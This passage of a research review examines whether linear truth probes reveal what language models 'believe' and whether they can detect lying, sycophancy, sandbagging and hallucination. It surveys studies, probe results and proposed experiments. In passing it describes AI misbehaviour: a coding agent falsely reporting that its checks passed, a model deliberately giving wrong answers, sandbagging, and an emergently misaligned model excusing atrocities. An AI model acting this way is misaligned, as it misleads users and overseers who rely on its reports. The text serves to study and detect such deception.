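| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The last column averages the two probabilities, with weights chosen on separate examples. In four of the six cases the average did better than the probe alone, so the output contained information that the probe did not capture. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the probe detects the truth and the output distorts it.

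Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's output assigns a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the probe assigns it 0.48. The probe is close to guessing and happens to lean the right way. Scoring only right and wrong answers hides this, so it can look as if the probe has found knowledge that the model's output contradicts.

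The probes also had an advantage in the comparison because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models were given none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kinds of question, its output beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Some of the original gap therefore arose because the model had not been trained on the task. The CREAK results may also depend on the prompt's wording, since Liu and colleagues tried only one template per experiment and think a better one probably exists.

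With larger models, researchers can now produce confident disagreement between a probe and a model's answer on demand. Von Klinski and colleagues had models play characters who deny basic facts. They used only questions that each model had answered correctly when asked five times in its ordinary role as an assistant, so uncertainty can't explain the disagreement. But the disagreement was caused by an instruction to play a part, so it remains unclear what the probe's reading represents.

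### What a truth probe might be tracking

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a probe can score well on true and false sentences without finding anything that should be called a belief. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, accuracy was 81 to 83 per cent on ordinary scientific facts but 37 to 41 per cent on the negated facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

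The probes had apparently learned something that matches truth in the training set but not elsewhere. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that was trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, and so labels a cow on a beach as a camel. They list properties that a truth probe could track instead, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "believed by person X". Better data can rule out some of these but not all, because researchers can only train on sentences whose truth they can label with confidence, and such sentences tend to be verifiable and widely accepted.

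Training without labels doesn't solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes a sentence and its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second penalises the probe for assigning 0.5 to both. But a probe that gives 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every negated one gets a perfect score, whether or not the sentences are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this. At the last layer they gave plain sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true, and no run exceeded 57 per cent accuracy.

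The difficulty is more general than negation. For any sentence x and any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" therefore satisfies the same consistency requirement as one that tracks truth.

Even an accurate probe might not be detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle and are always right, but the uncle doesn't believe them and follows his own advice when he buys shares. A researcher who compared the forecasts with the uncle's statements would find a large gap even though the uncle is sincere.

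They draw on work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to set three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use the pattern to do its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. A probe's accuracy is evidence about only the first condition.

None of this shows that models lack beliefs. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, gives the example of an investor who cares only about returns but needs beliefs about companies to earn them. A model trained only to predict the next word might likewise need to track what is true, but whether it does is an empirical question. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and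 use. Testing for use requires intervening on the model, for example by removing truth directions while it plays a persona.

### A reply to the negation failures

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain why probes fail on negated sentences without giving up the idea that models represent truth. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, g, tracks truth in general. The other, q, tracks truth in plain statements and points the opposite way for negated ones. Roughly, a statement's activations lie at

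m + t(g + s·q)

where m is an average, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Truth in plain statements thus lies along g + q, and truth in negated statements along g − q.

A probe that has seen only plain statements will point along g + q. If g and q are perpendicular, its response to truth in a negated statement is proportional to

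(g + q)·(g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

If q is the longer of the two, this is negative, and the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones. That would explain accuracy below 50 per cent. It may also explain why 550 negations helped so little, since plain sentences outnumbered them in the training set by almost 30 to one.

After separating the two directions, the method classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. It reached 95 per cent on scenarios in which the model wrote the lies, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression. Similar subspaces appeared in several models, including LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B.

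This is a good answer to the negation results, but it does not address the condition of use. Bürger and colleagues also accept that g could be a combination of other features, since nobody can test every kind of sentence. Bürger later helped von Klinski and colleagues run experiments in which a probe trained on both plain and negated statements scored only 0.07 on the test with the formatting rule. Adding another kind of training example fixed that fault too.

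One of their tests matches an item on Levinstein and Herrmann's list. The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to voice this belief. Four of the earlier probes scored between 0.62 and 0.79 at telling right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that they partly tracked Nora's belief. Four others tracked the correct arithmetic almost perfectly. So far, every fault that researchers have understood could be fixed by changing the training data, which favours Bürger's side. But they usually discover a fault only after a probe has failed, as Levinstein and Herrmann would expect.

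### Truth readings that change during a conversation

If a probe reads a stable belief, irrelevant text shouldn't change its reading much. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that irrelevant context still shifted a sentence's position along the probe's direction considerably. The same experiments also give some support to the opposing view, because moving a premise along that direction partly determined where a related conclusion ended up, which is how a belief about the premise should behave.

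Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers, the classifier's classifications reversed. They suspected that the classifier had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples until it identified factual answers correctly with and without the opposite-day prompt.

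Even the improved classifier's ratings changed over longer conversations. At the start of a conversation about whether the model was conscious, it rated "no" as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but afterwards it rated "yes" as more factual. A conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and declared itself a god similarly changed the ratings for questions about that topic. Ratings for general facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, hardly changed.

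Gemma had not written these conversations, and replaying a script was enough to cause the change. A story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be taking on a role the conversation suggests. It is also possible that the direction no longer represents "factual" in that context. In either case, a detector calibrated at the start of the conversation might find no gap when the model later makes a false claim, because the reading has changed along with the output.

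### Labelling a lie requires knowing the belief

Smith and colleagues raise a problem with testing any deception detector: the test requires examples that researchers can confidently label deceptive or honest, and those labels depend on what the model believed and wanted.

On this view, beliefs and desires are tools for predicting what an agent will do. Given any two of belief, desire and action, an observer can often work out the third. With animals, observers can usually assume a desire for food or safety and infer the belief from the behaviour. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same reply. In plain conversation, the model's only actions are its words, so if it makes two contradictory statements, observers can't tell from its behaviour which one it believes.

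Their examples show how much a judgment of dishonesty can depend on interpretation. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays the guard of a secret facility under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would count this response as dishonest. The researchers suspect that the model was writing fiction, and when they told it to stop role-playing after MASK prompts, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. Gemini also rated most MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users, although being asked about plausibility may have made it more likely to rate them as implausible.

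Another prompt seemed to change the belief itself. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect, and they take this as evidence that Gemini had accepted the claim. If so, its answer contradicts what it would say in other contexts but isn't a lie. The comparison doesn't fully rule out obedience, since "you are Qwen" may be a stronger instruction to stay in character.

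A third case involved an early version of a dataset meant to provoke lies. The prompt said that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so. Smith and colleagues think Gemma faced a conflict between refusing and following the format instruction.

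They considered several ways round the problem:

- Researchers could look for knowing falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but they would still have to establish what the model knows.
- They could use written reasoning in which the model states a plan to deceive. The labels would be clear, but a detector that passed might recognise only deception that the model puts into words.
- They could train a belief into a model and then train it to lie. They would still have to check that the belief had taken hold, as Cooney and colleagues later did with their model organisms.
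- They could study agents that write code or use tools, whose actions can contradict what they say. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, though real behaviour has more possible explanations than a constructed test.

The argument is about evidence and does not rule out that some current detector works. It has less force against von Klinski and colleagues, who compare a reply with the model's ordinary answers rather than its present beliefs. They reason that users see the same false content whatever its cause. Other researchers can reproduce such labels, but under this method a model that follows instructions to play a medieval physician counts as lying.

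### Role-play compared with broad misbehaviour

Researchers can measure how far a role changes what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin in 1882. For each character, they collected claims now known to be false that the person would have accepted. One of Darwin's was that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. They matched these with false claims the person would have rejected, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. Since both sets are false, they differ only in whether the character would have believed them.

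The researchers scored the claims with truth probes, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also presented each claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended it. Finally, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

The table compares three kinds of training. The first used 300 question-and-answer examples in character. The second, Open Character Training, trained the model to match a written description of the character, then trained it on self-descriptions in that character's voice. The third produced *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

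| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character examples | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the lightest training, Darwin's claims barely moved towards "true". In one example from Sturgeon and colleagues, the model, speaking as Darwin, said that the aether exists. When challenged, it stayed in character but said that it was no physicist and should not have spoken so confidently. The misaligned model said that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities was perfectly reasonable, and repeated the claim almost word for word when challenged.

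The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the shift of 0.28 is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, while the other two are for outdated beliefs. The outdated beliefs also sounded plausible from the start. They scored 0.43 after the lightest training, so they must have been at about 0.38 before it. A shift of 0.28 is well short of the full distance from false to true, so it would be too strong to say that the misaligned model had come to believe the claims.

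von Klinski and colleagues object that the statements appeared in the user's turn, which leaves it unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that moving them to the model's turn didn't change the results significantly, although the model still hadn't composed them.

The results weaken one part of the sceptical case, because ordinary role-play mostly left the truth readings unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues saw much larger changes, but for claims that had been the subject of a long conversation, and with a different model and probe. The results also give sceptics a clear case of a gap without deception, since a model can speak as Darwin while its activations still represent the claim as doubtful. The misaligned model poses the opposite problem for a detector, because its truth readings moved towards its false claims, narrowing the gap even though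 its behaviour had become worse.

### Training a model to contradict what it represents

In July 2026, two researchers asked whether training a model on a gap between information and answer could make it dishonest in general. They gave Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and told it to reason about the writer's gender and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29 per cent of the time. They then trained copies of the model on this reasoning, some with correct final answers and others with wrong ones. The wrong answers were either Qwen's own mistakes or correct answers that the researchers had reversed.

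Whether the training answers were true or false made almost no difference. On 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese government censors, training on either kind of answer lowered the use of official framing by about 14 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern. The false answers had not made the models less honest.

For a harder test, the researchers selected 34 replies that were persuasive but wrong. A probe on Qwen's activations from before it began to reason recovered the writer's gender in 74 per cent of these cases, though Qwen's answer was wrong in all of them. Training on the replies pushed the censorship answers slightly towards official framing but left the rate of lying on MASK unchanged. The researchers infer that a conflict between latent information and a spoken answer is not enough to produce a general disposition to deceive. They suggest that this might also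 require a stable role, persistent private information, and repeated success at hiding it.

Levinstein and Herrmann's uncle example may apply here too. The researchers trained their probe on the writers' true genders, so the probe could have picked up clues that Qwen never used in its answer. In that case, Qwen was not contradicting a belief, and the training contained no lies to learn from. The harder test had only 34 examples, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

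### What the sceptical view predicts

If the sceptical view is right, much of the gap on ordinary questions should disappear when a model becomes better calibrated or more practised at the task, even if it becomes no more honest. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning result fits this prediction. The other two views give no reason to expect it. On those views, the model detects an error and then overrides that signal, so the gap would close only if the overriding stopped, whether one mechanism or several were responsible for it.

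The sceptical view also implies that a detector can give different readings for the same false sentence, depending on how the model interprets the context. The detector should flag sincere role-play and miss falsehoods that a conversation or training has led the model to treat as true. Its failures would then depend on the model's interpretation, whereas if the signals overlap only in part, failures should depend on the type of lie.

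The views also differ on whether the probe's score should predict what a model does next. Sturgeon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between the score for a claim and whether a model playing a character would defend it. The rate of defence rose from about 7 per cent for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27 per cent for claims one standard deviation above it. This weak link suggests that the score is related to the model's commitments but is a poor measure of them.

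An agent's later actions would provide a sharper test. Suppose a coding agent reports that its software passed every check, but a probe on its activations indicates that the report is false. If the agent believes the checks failed, it should act on that belief, for example by avoiding the broken code in later work. If the probe has only extracted information the agent doesn't use, the agent should keep building on the code as if it worked.

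## What sharing a mechanism would mean, and whether the signal drives the answer

Researchers who report that two failures share a mechanism, or that they don't, may be making any of four claims:

- The same attention heads respond in both failures.
- Those heads write in the same direction in both.
- A probe trained on one failure detects the other.
- Removing the signal changes the model's behaviour in both.

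Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others. Some studies appear to conflict because their results bear on different claims.

### Which study supports which claim

Pandey's overlap of 40 to 87 per cent between top-ranked heads supports the claim about heads, but two failures could use the same heads while other components do different work. In Gemma-2-2B, the leading shared heads attend to the same tokens, such as punctuation and the word "correct", whether the user is right or wrong. Pandey infers that those tokens already carry information about correctness before the heads read them. Some earlier step must have detected that the claim was false, and the overlap can't show whether the two tasks share that step.

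The evidence about directions is more mixed. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine between a head's outputs on sycophancy and on true-or-false statements averaged 0.43 over the leading heads but ranged from −0.27 to 0.80, so at least one head's outputs pointed in partly opposite directions on the two tasks. In Pandey's separate test of Gemma-3-27B, the two tasks shared eight of their top 15 heads, but the average cosine was 0.06. Pandey attributes this result to unusually large outputs in the model's first layer and leaves the model out of the head analysis. If so, ranking heads by the size of their output can produce a large overlap with almost no agreement in direction.

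Pandey reports all the relevant measures for three models. The "overall cosine" measures how closely the sycophancy and true-or-false directions align in the residual stream at late layers.

| Model | Shared heads | Average cosine of leading heads | Overall cosine | Probe transfer (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58% | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

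Qwen2.5-1.5B has the most similar overall directions but the worst transfer, while Qwen3-8B has the least similar directions but the best transfer. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that neither measure can replace the other.

A cosine also needs a suitable baseline. Luikham compares cosines of about 0.5 between spontaneous and instructed deception with a chance level of 0.011, which is roughly what random directions in 8,192 dimensions would give. When Pandey shuffled the labels instead, the 95th percentile of the resulting cosines was between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the model. The shuffled values are probably higher because real activations vary mostly along a few directions. Luikham's cosines may therefore be closer to chance than they look.

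Some of the overlap has little to do with falsehood. Using a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, Pandey found that sycophancy and true-or-false statements shared 41 of their top 100 features. But both also shared features with the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Sycophancy shared 24 with that task, and true-or-false statements shared 32. Pandey concludes that the shared structure is for evaluating statements in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

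There is less evidence that removing a shared mechanism changes both behaviours. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B greatly increased sycophancy but left factual accuracy almost unchanged. A more direct test is to remove the direction for one task and measure the effect on the other. In Mistral-7B, removing the true-or-false direction reduced sycophancy by 14 per cent, but removing the sycophancy direction increased the model's separation of true from false statements by 11 per cent.

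After Pandey trained Mistral against sycophancy, each removal weakened the other task, by 22 and 18 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, the reductions after the same training were 42 and 54 per cent. These results are the best evidence for a signal that controls both behaviours, though in Mistral the effect ran in both directions only after this training.

Ying and colleagues studied directions and transfer, not heads. The poor transfer they found between factual truth and sycophancy is therefore consistent with Pandey's head overlap, and their success with a probe trained on every domain isn't evidence for the overlap.

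### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, x and y. For honest replies, they vary independently around 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. Failure A adds 2 to x only, and failure B adds 2 to y only, so the two failures have no signal in common.

With bell-shaped noise of this kind, a probe's AUROC is

Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the average scores of dishonest and honest replies, in standard deviations of the score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe trained on A reads x. Its d is 2 on A and 0 on B. A probe that reads x + y sees a shift of 2 in both cases, but the noise from the two numbers adds up to a standard deviation of √2, so its d is 1.41.

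| Probe | AUROC on A | AUROC on B |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| y | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| x + y | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The combined probe does a little worse on each failure than the probe specialised for it, because it also picks up noise from the number irrelevant to that failure. With shifts of 4 instead of 2, it would score 0.98 on both failures, almost as high as the specialised probes. So a probe trained jointly on several failures can succeed even if they have nothing in common, as long as each leaves a trace that a linear probe can add to the total.

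Failed transfer is equally weak evidence against shared heads. A single attention head could write both shifts, adding 2 to x in failure A and 2 to y in failure B. Pandey's ranking depends on the length of what a head writes, which is 2 in both cases, so this head would rank equally high for A and B. The heads for the two failures would overlap completely, yet a probe trained on A would still perform at chance on B.

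Even removing a direction can mislead if researchers fitted it to both failures, because behaviour could change in both when only one of them used the signal. Suppose the model's answer depends only on x. Removing the x + y direction moves A's average position from (2, 0) to (1, −1), which halves the signal that was driving the answer. It moves B's from (0, 2) to (−1, 1), which changes x from 0 to −1 even though B's signal was in y and had no effect on the answer.

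Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their broad truth direction worked for detection but not for steering. They suggest that such a direction may be a sum of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones influence the output. The narrow directions that helped with steering made wrong answers less likely but did not make correct ones more likely.

### Can transfer be both 0.83 and 0.55?

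The sharpest conflict in this literature is about transfer between sycophancy and factual falsehood. Pandey reports an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on three models and 0.61 on a fourth, while Ying and colleagues report about 0.55. Both used logistic regression, but almost everything else about the studies differed.

| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, then Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.3-70B |
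| Probe trained on | Sycophancy prompts | True and false statements |
| Probe tested on | True and false statements | Sycophantic replies |
| Sycophancy questions | Trivia | Technical multiple choice, with a biography of an expert user |
| What counts as a sycophantic example | The user is wrong | The model switched to the user's answer |
| Tokens read | Last token of the prompt | Average over the model's answer |
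| Layer | 85 per cent of the way through | 33 of 80 |

The direction of transfer explains little of the difference, since Ying and colleagues' probes also failed to transfer from sycophancy to their five truth types. The layer could matter more. In Gemma-2-2B, Pandey's 0.83 comes from layer 22 of 26, and a probe at layer 14 scored only 0.67.

A more basic difference is that Pandey's labels mark whether the user is wrong, not whether the model gives in. The training and test prompts also both ask the model to judge a claim, either with "Am I correct?" or by asking whether a statement is true or false. The result shows that a model is in similar states when it is about to judge a user's claim and when it is about to judge a bare statement, but it provides little evidence about a model that is giving in or lying.

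Yet the signal Pandey describes should have helped in Ying and colleagues' study too. There, the user names an answer the model had rejected in the cases where it lies, and the answer it had chosen in the honest comparison. If the model represents that the user is wrong, and that signal lasts until the model answers, a truth probe should be able to separate the two cases, but it mostly couldn't.

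The signal may be present when the model finishes reading the claim and fade by the time it writes the answer. The expert biographies or the difficulty of the technical questions could also be the cause. Researchers could narrow down the cause by running both probes on the same sycophantic replies, once at the end of the prompt and once on the answer.

Pandey reconciles the results differently, arguing that a logistic regression trained on the full residual stream learns task-specific features as well as the shared signal, so the probes for two tasks end up nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. A simple difference of averages is supposed to keep only the shared part, and transfer then succeeds at 0.83.

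This explanation has several problems. Pandey describes the probe that scored 0.83 as a logistic regression on the residual stream, which is the type of probe that, on this explanation, causes the failure. A difference of averages also can't distinguish shared features from specific ones. In the two-dimensional example, the difference of averages for A is (2, 0), which contains nothing of B. Ying and colleagues also tried differences of averages, but chose logistic regression because of how well it transferred between their five truth types. Finally, the results with the Mahalanobis cosine show that an ordinary cosine of 0.1 doesn't rule out good transfer.

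*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reported limited overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth. Pandey attributes this to differences in prompt format and claims to have avoided them by using identical templates. However, Pandey's templates are identical within each task but differ between the two tasks, so format could still affect the comparison.

### Whether the truth signal drives the answer

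A signal could score high on all of these measures even if the model never uses it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested for this by asking models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 3 to 6 per cent of that era's false beliefs true without the persona and 41 to 89 per cent with it. The persona also moved the truth probes' readings towards "true".

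Removing the truth directions undid between 0 and 13 per cent of the persona's effect on the answers. It should have undone most of the effect if the persona worked by changing what the model represents as true. As an invented example, if the persona had raised a model's endorsement rate from 5 to 65 per cent, even the largest reduction would leave the rate at about 57 per cent. A truth probe at the position of the answer correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, but accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when light fine-tuning replaced the prompt.

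The finding weakens the case for making models honest by adjusting their truth directions. It matters less for detection, since a probe can be useful even if the signal it detects doesn't cause the answer. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. Ying and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that each carried truth information across domains, so the removal may have left some of that information in place.

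The readings also differ from those in earlier work. Sturgeon and colleagues found that light role-play training barely changed their truth probes' readings, whereas the readings from Ghosh's probes shifted to match the persona. The two studies induced and measured roles differently, but in both, a model could endorse a falsehood for reasons its truth readings did not explain.

#### Raising a model's confidence

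In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) ran a related test of whether a model represents how likely it is to solve a problem. They trained probes on 423 maths problems that a model had solved and 423 of similar length that it had not. The probes predicted success with 70 to 75 per cent accuracy from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

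They then added the probe's direction to the activations on problems the model was likely to fail. On hard maths problems, the probe's estimate of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, while accuracy stayed at 8.4 per cent. The result was the same for logic puzzles, coding and planning, where accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

The jump in the probe's estimate is less impressive than it looks. The researchers took the steering direction from the probe's own weights, w. Adding αw to the activations h changes the probe's score to

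w·(h + αw) + b = w·h + b + α‖w‖²

so a large enough α will bring the estimate close to 1 whatever the direction means to the model. A rise from 0.04 to 0.97 requires the score to increase by about 6.7. This confirms that the researchers moved the activations a long way along the probe's axis, but not that the model became more confident in any other sense.

Confidence alone also should not allow a model to solve a problem it lacks the ability to solve. The reverse test is more informative. When Sanyal and colleagues steered a model's representations of solvable problems towards "unsolvable", accuracy again did not change, even though the model could solve these problems and so had room to do worse. If sandbagging worked by making a model represent problems as too hard, this steering should have lowered accuracy too.

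A signal that has no effect on solving a problem may still affect what a model says about its solution. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes steering Qwen3 along a direction representing whether the model is on the right track. The researchers gave the model 400 unfinished solutions to competition maths problems and asked whether each would probably turn out correct. Positive steering produced more "yes" answers, and negative steering produced fewer. When they reversed the question, the effect reversed too, so the steering had not simply made the model more likely to say yes. The effect on the model's answers is more relevant to honesty research than any effect on problem-solving, because the gap concerns what a model reports.

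#### Detecting deception and controlling it

In Luikham's experiments on Llama-3.1-70B, probes for detecting deception transferred better when they came from spontaneous deception, but steering was generally more effective with directions from instructed deception. Adding an instructed direction to the activations raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, as rated by another model, while the corresponding spontaneous direction raised it to only 46. Omission was an exception, with the spontaneous direction slightly more effective on spontaneous prompts.

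Probes worked best on the tokens of the reply, but steering worked best with directions from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of only 0.53. The directions for the two settings were almost perpendicular there, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, although these figures come from a slightly later layer than the steering directions.

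One possible explanation is that the instructed direction partly encodes the instruction to lie, so adding it works much like giving the instruction. The steering result would then show that adding this direction is enough to produce fabrication, but not that spontaneous fabrication normally depends on it. Subtracting the direction made fabrication and omission rarer, but it also pushes the model towards the state it is in when told to be honest. In the scenarios where the model had fabricated without being told to, subtracting the instructed direction turned 97 per cent of the replies honest, compared with 35 per cent for random directions. The instructed direction clearly has an effect of its own, but many of those fabrications were easy to disturb, since even random directions removed about a third of them.

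Luikham cites a similar separation for hallucination. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction used to detect whether a model knows about a subject is perpendicular to the one that makes it decline to answer questions about that subject.

Other studies have found that probe directions do control behaviour. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reports that steering models along these directions reliably changes their behaviour, with particularly encouraging results for individual attention heads. Pandey's interventions on sycophancy also had large effects. Removing the sycophancy direction from Gemma-2-27B raised its agreement with wrong claims from 10.5 to 100 per cent. Whether a truth-related signal drives the answer therefore seems to depend on the task and on how researchers extract the direction. A large effect in sycophancy doesn't show that the same signal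 operates in sandbagging or strategic deception.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

None of these studies tests one causal intervention, fixed in advance, on all four failures in the same model. To run such a test, researchers could take an error direction from sycophancy prompts and choose the layer, tokens and removal method before looking at the other failures. They should not train the direction on all four, because the result could be a sum of unrelated signals that affects all four, as x + y did in the example.

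If the direction carries a signal that a claim is false, and all the deliberate failures depend on it, its removal should have different effects on each:

| Failure | Expected effect of removing the error signal |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The model agrees with more wrong claims |
| Sandbagging, by choosing wrong options on a four-option test | The score rises towards 25 per cent, because the model can no longer avoid the right option |
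| Strategic deception, in yes-or-no answers | The answers become less reliably false |
| Hallucination, when the model has the fact wrong | Little change |

An intervention that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to satisfy all these predictions. The researchers would also need to remove random directions of similar size, and to check how much the intervention changes honest answers to the same questions. If only sycophancy changed, the result would favour separate mechanisms. If nothing changed, the signal might be a by-product of the kind Ghosh describes, or the model might hold a second copy of it elsewhere. Training a new probe after the removal would help to distinguish these two explanations, because the probe could still detect a linear copy.

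## Whether hallucination belongs with the other three

Hallucination is the hardest of the four failures to fit into a single account, because a sincere error leaves no gap to find. But researchers use the word for at least three situations, which differ in what the model represents:

- The model lacks the fact and has no sign of this. Many texts repeat the myth that Einstein failed mathematics at school, and a model that absorbed the myth could repeat it with full confidence.
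- The model lacks the fact but represents its own uncertainty. Asked for a stranger's birthday, it may name a date while its activations indicate that it is guessing.
- The model holds the fact and still answers wrongly. Google's Gemma 2 9B usually names BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58, a bus, although a probe on its activations ranks Volvo's bus division first. BMW makes an engine called the B58.

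The third case is the only one in which the model holds a correct answer that its output could contradict. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate this case from the other two and report that it is common across models and datasets. They also find that different models hallucinate on different questions, so they recommend training detectors on each model's own mistakes.

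### What the activations reveal about an error

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues let four small models answer questions freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark. Their probes read the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas earlier probes had usually read the last token of a reply. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this change raised the AUROC for the chat version of Mistral 7B from 0.71 to 0.85.

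The best measure based on output probabilities alone scored 0.75 on the same answers. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the probe. So on factual questions, much of what the probe detects can also be detected from the model's output probabilities.

A probe on the last token of the question scored 0.76 for Mistral, before the model had written anything. The model had not yet made a claim to assess, so the probe was probably detecting how likely it was to get the question right. This is evidence for the second case, in which a model represents its own uncertainty.

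Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers to distinguish kinds of error. They trained probes to recognise each pattern from the model's activations on a single answer.

| Pattern over 30 answers | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
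| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Correct and incorrect at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |

The activations reveal guessing quite clearly, but a probe can barely recognise a wrong answer that the model keeps repeating. This would be expected if the model treats the repeated answer as true. However, the scores measure how well a probe identifies the pattern, not how well an error detector would catch the mistake. The last row also mixes the first and third cases, because the model gave the right answer at least once on some of those questions.

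Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine, and the probes transferred poorly between tasks. Most scores were above chance, but the researchers also counted reversed signals as successes, and the probes rarely did better than the output probabilities, which need no training. The probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth. As with the deception probes, part of the failure could come from incidental features of each training set.

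### Knowing an answer without giving it

The third case most resembles lying, since the model's own information counts against what it says. Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to pick one of Mistral's 30 answers to each question. This made little difference where Mistral was already mostly right. Where it was mostly wrong but sometimes right, or switched between two answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a mechanism favouring likely words may override one favouring true ones. They did not test this idea, which is close to Pandey's account of sycophancy.

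A probe that recognises wrong answers may be detecting only uncertainty, and a model can register that an answer is doubtful without holding the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore set a stricter test. They measure knowledge of a question as

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

where each pair consists of one correct and one incorrect answer. The ranking can come from the probabilities that the model outputs or from a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a higher average K than any measure based on output probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge.

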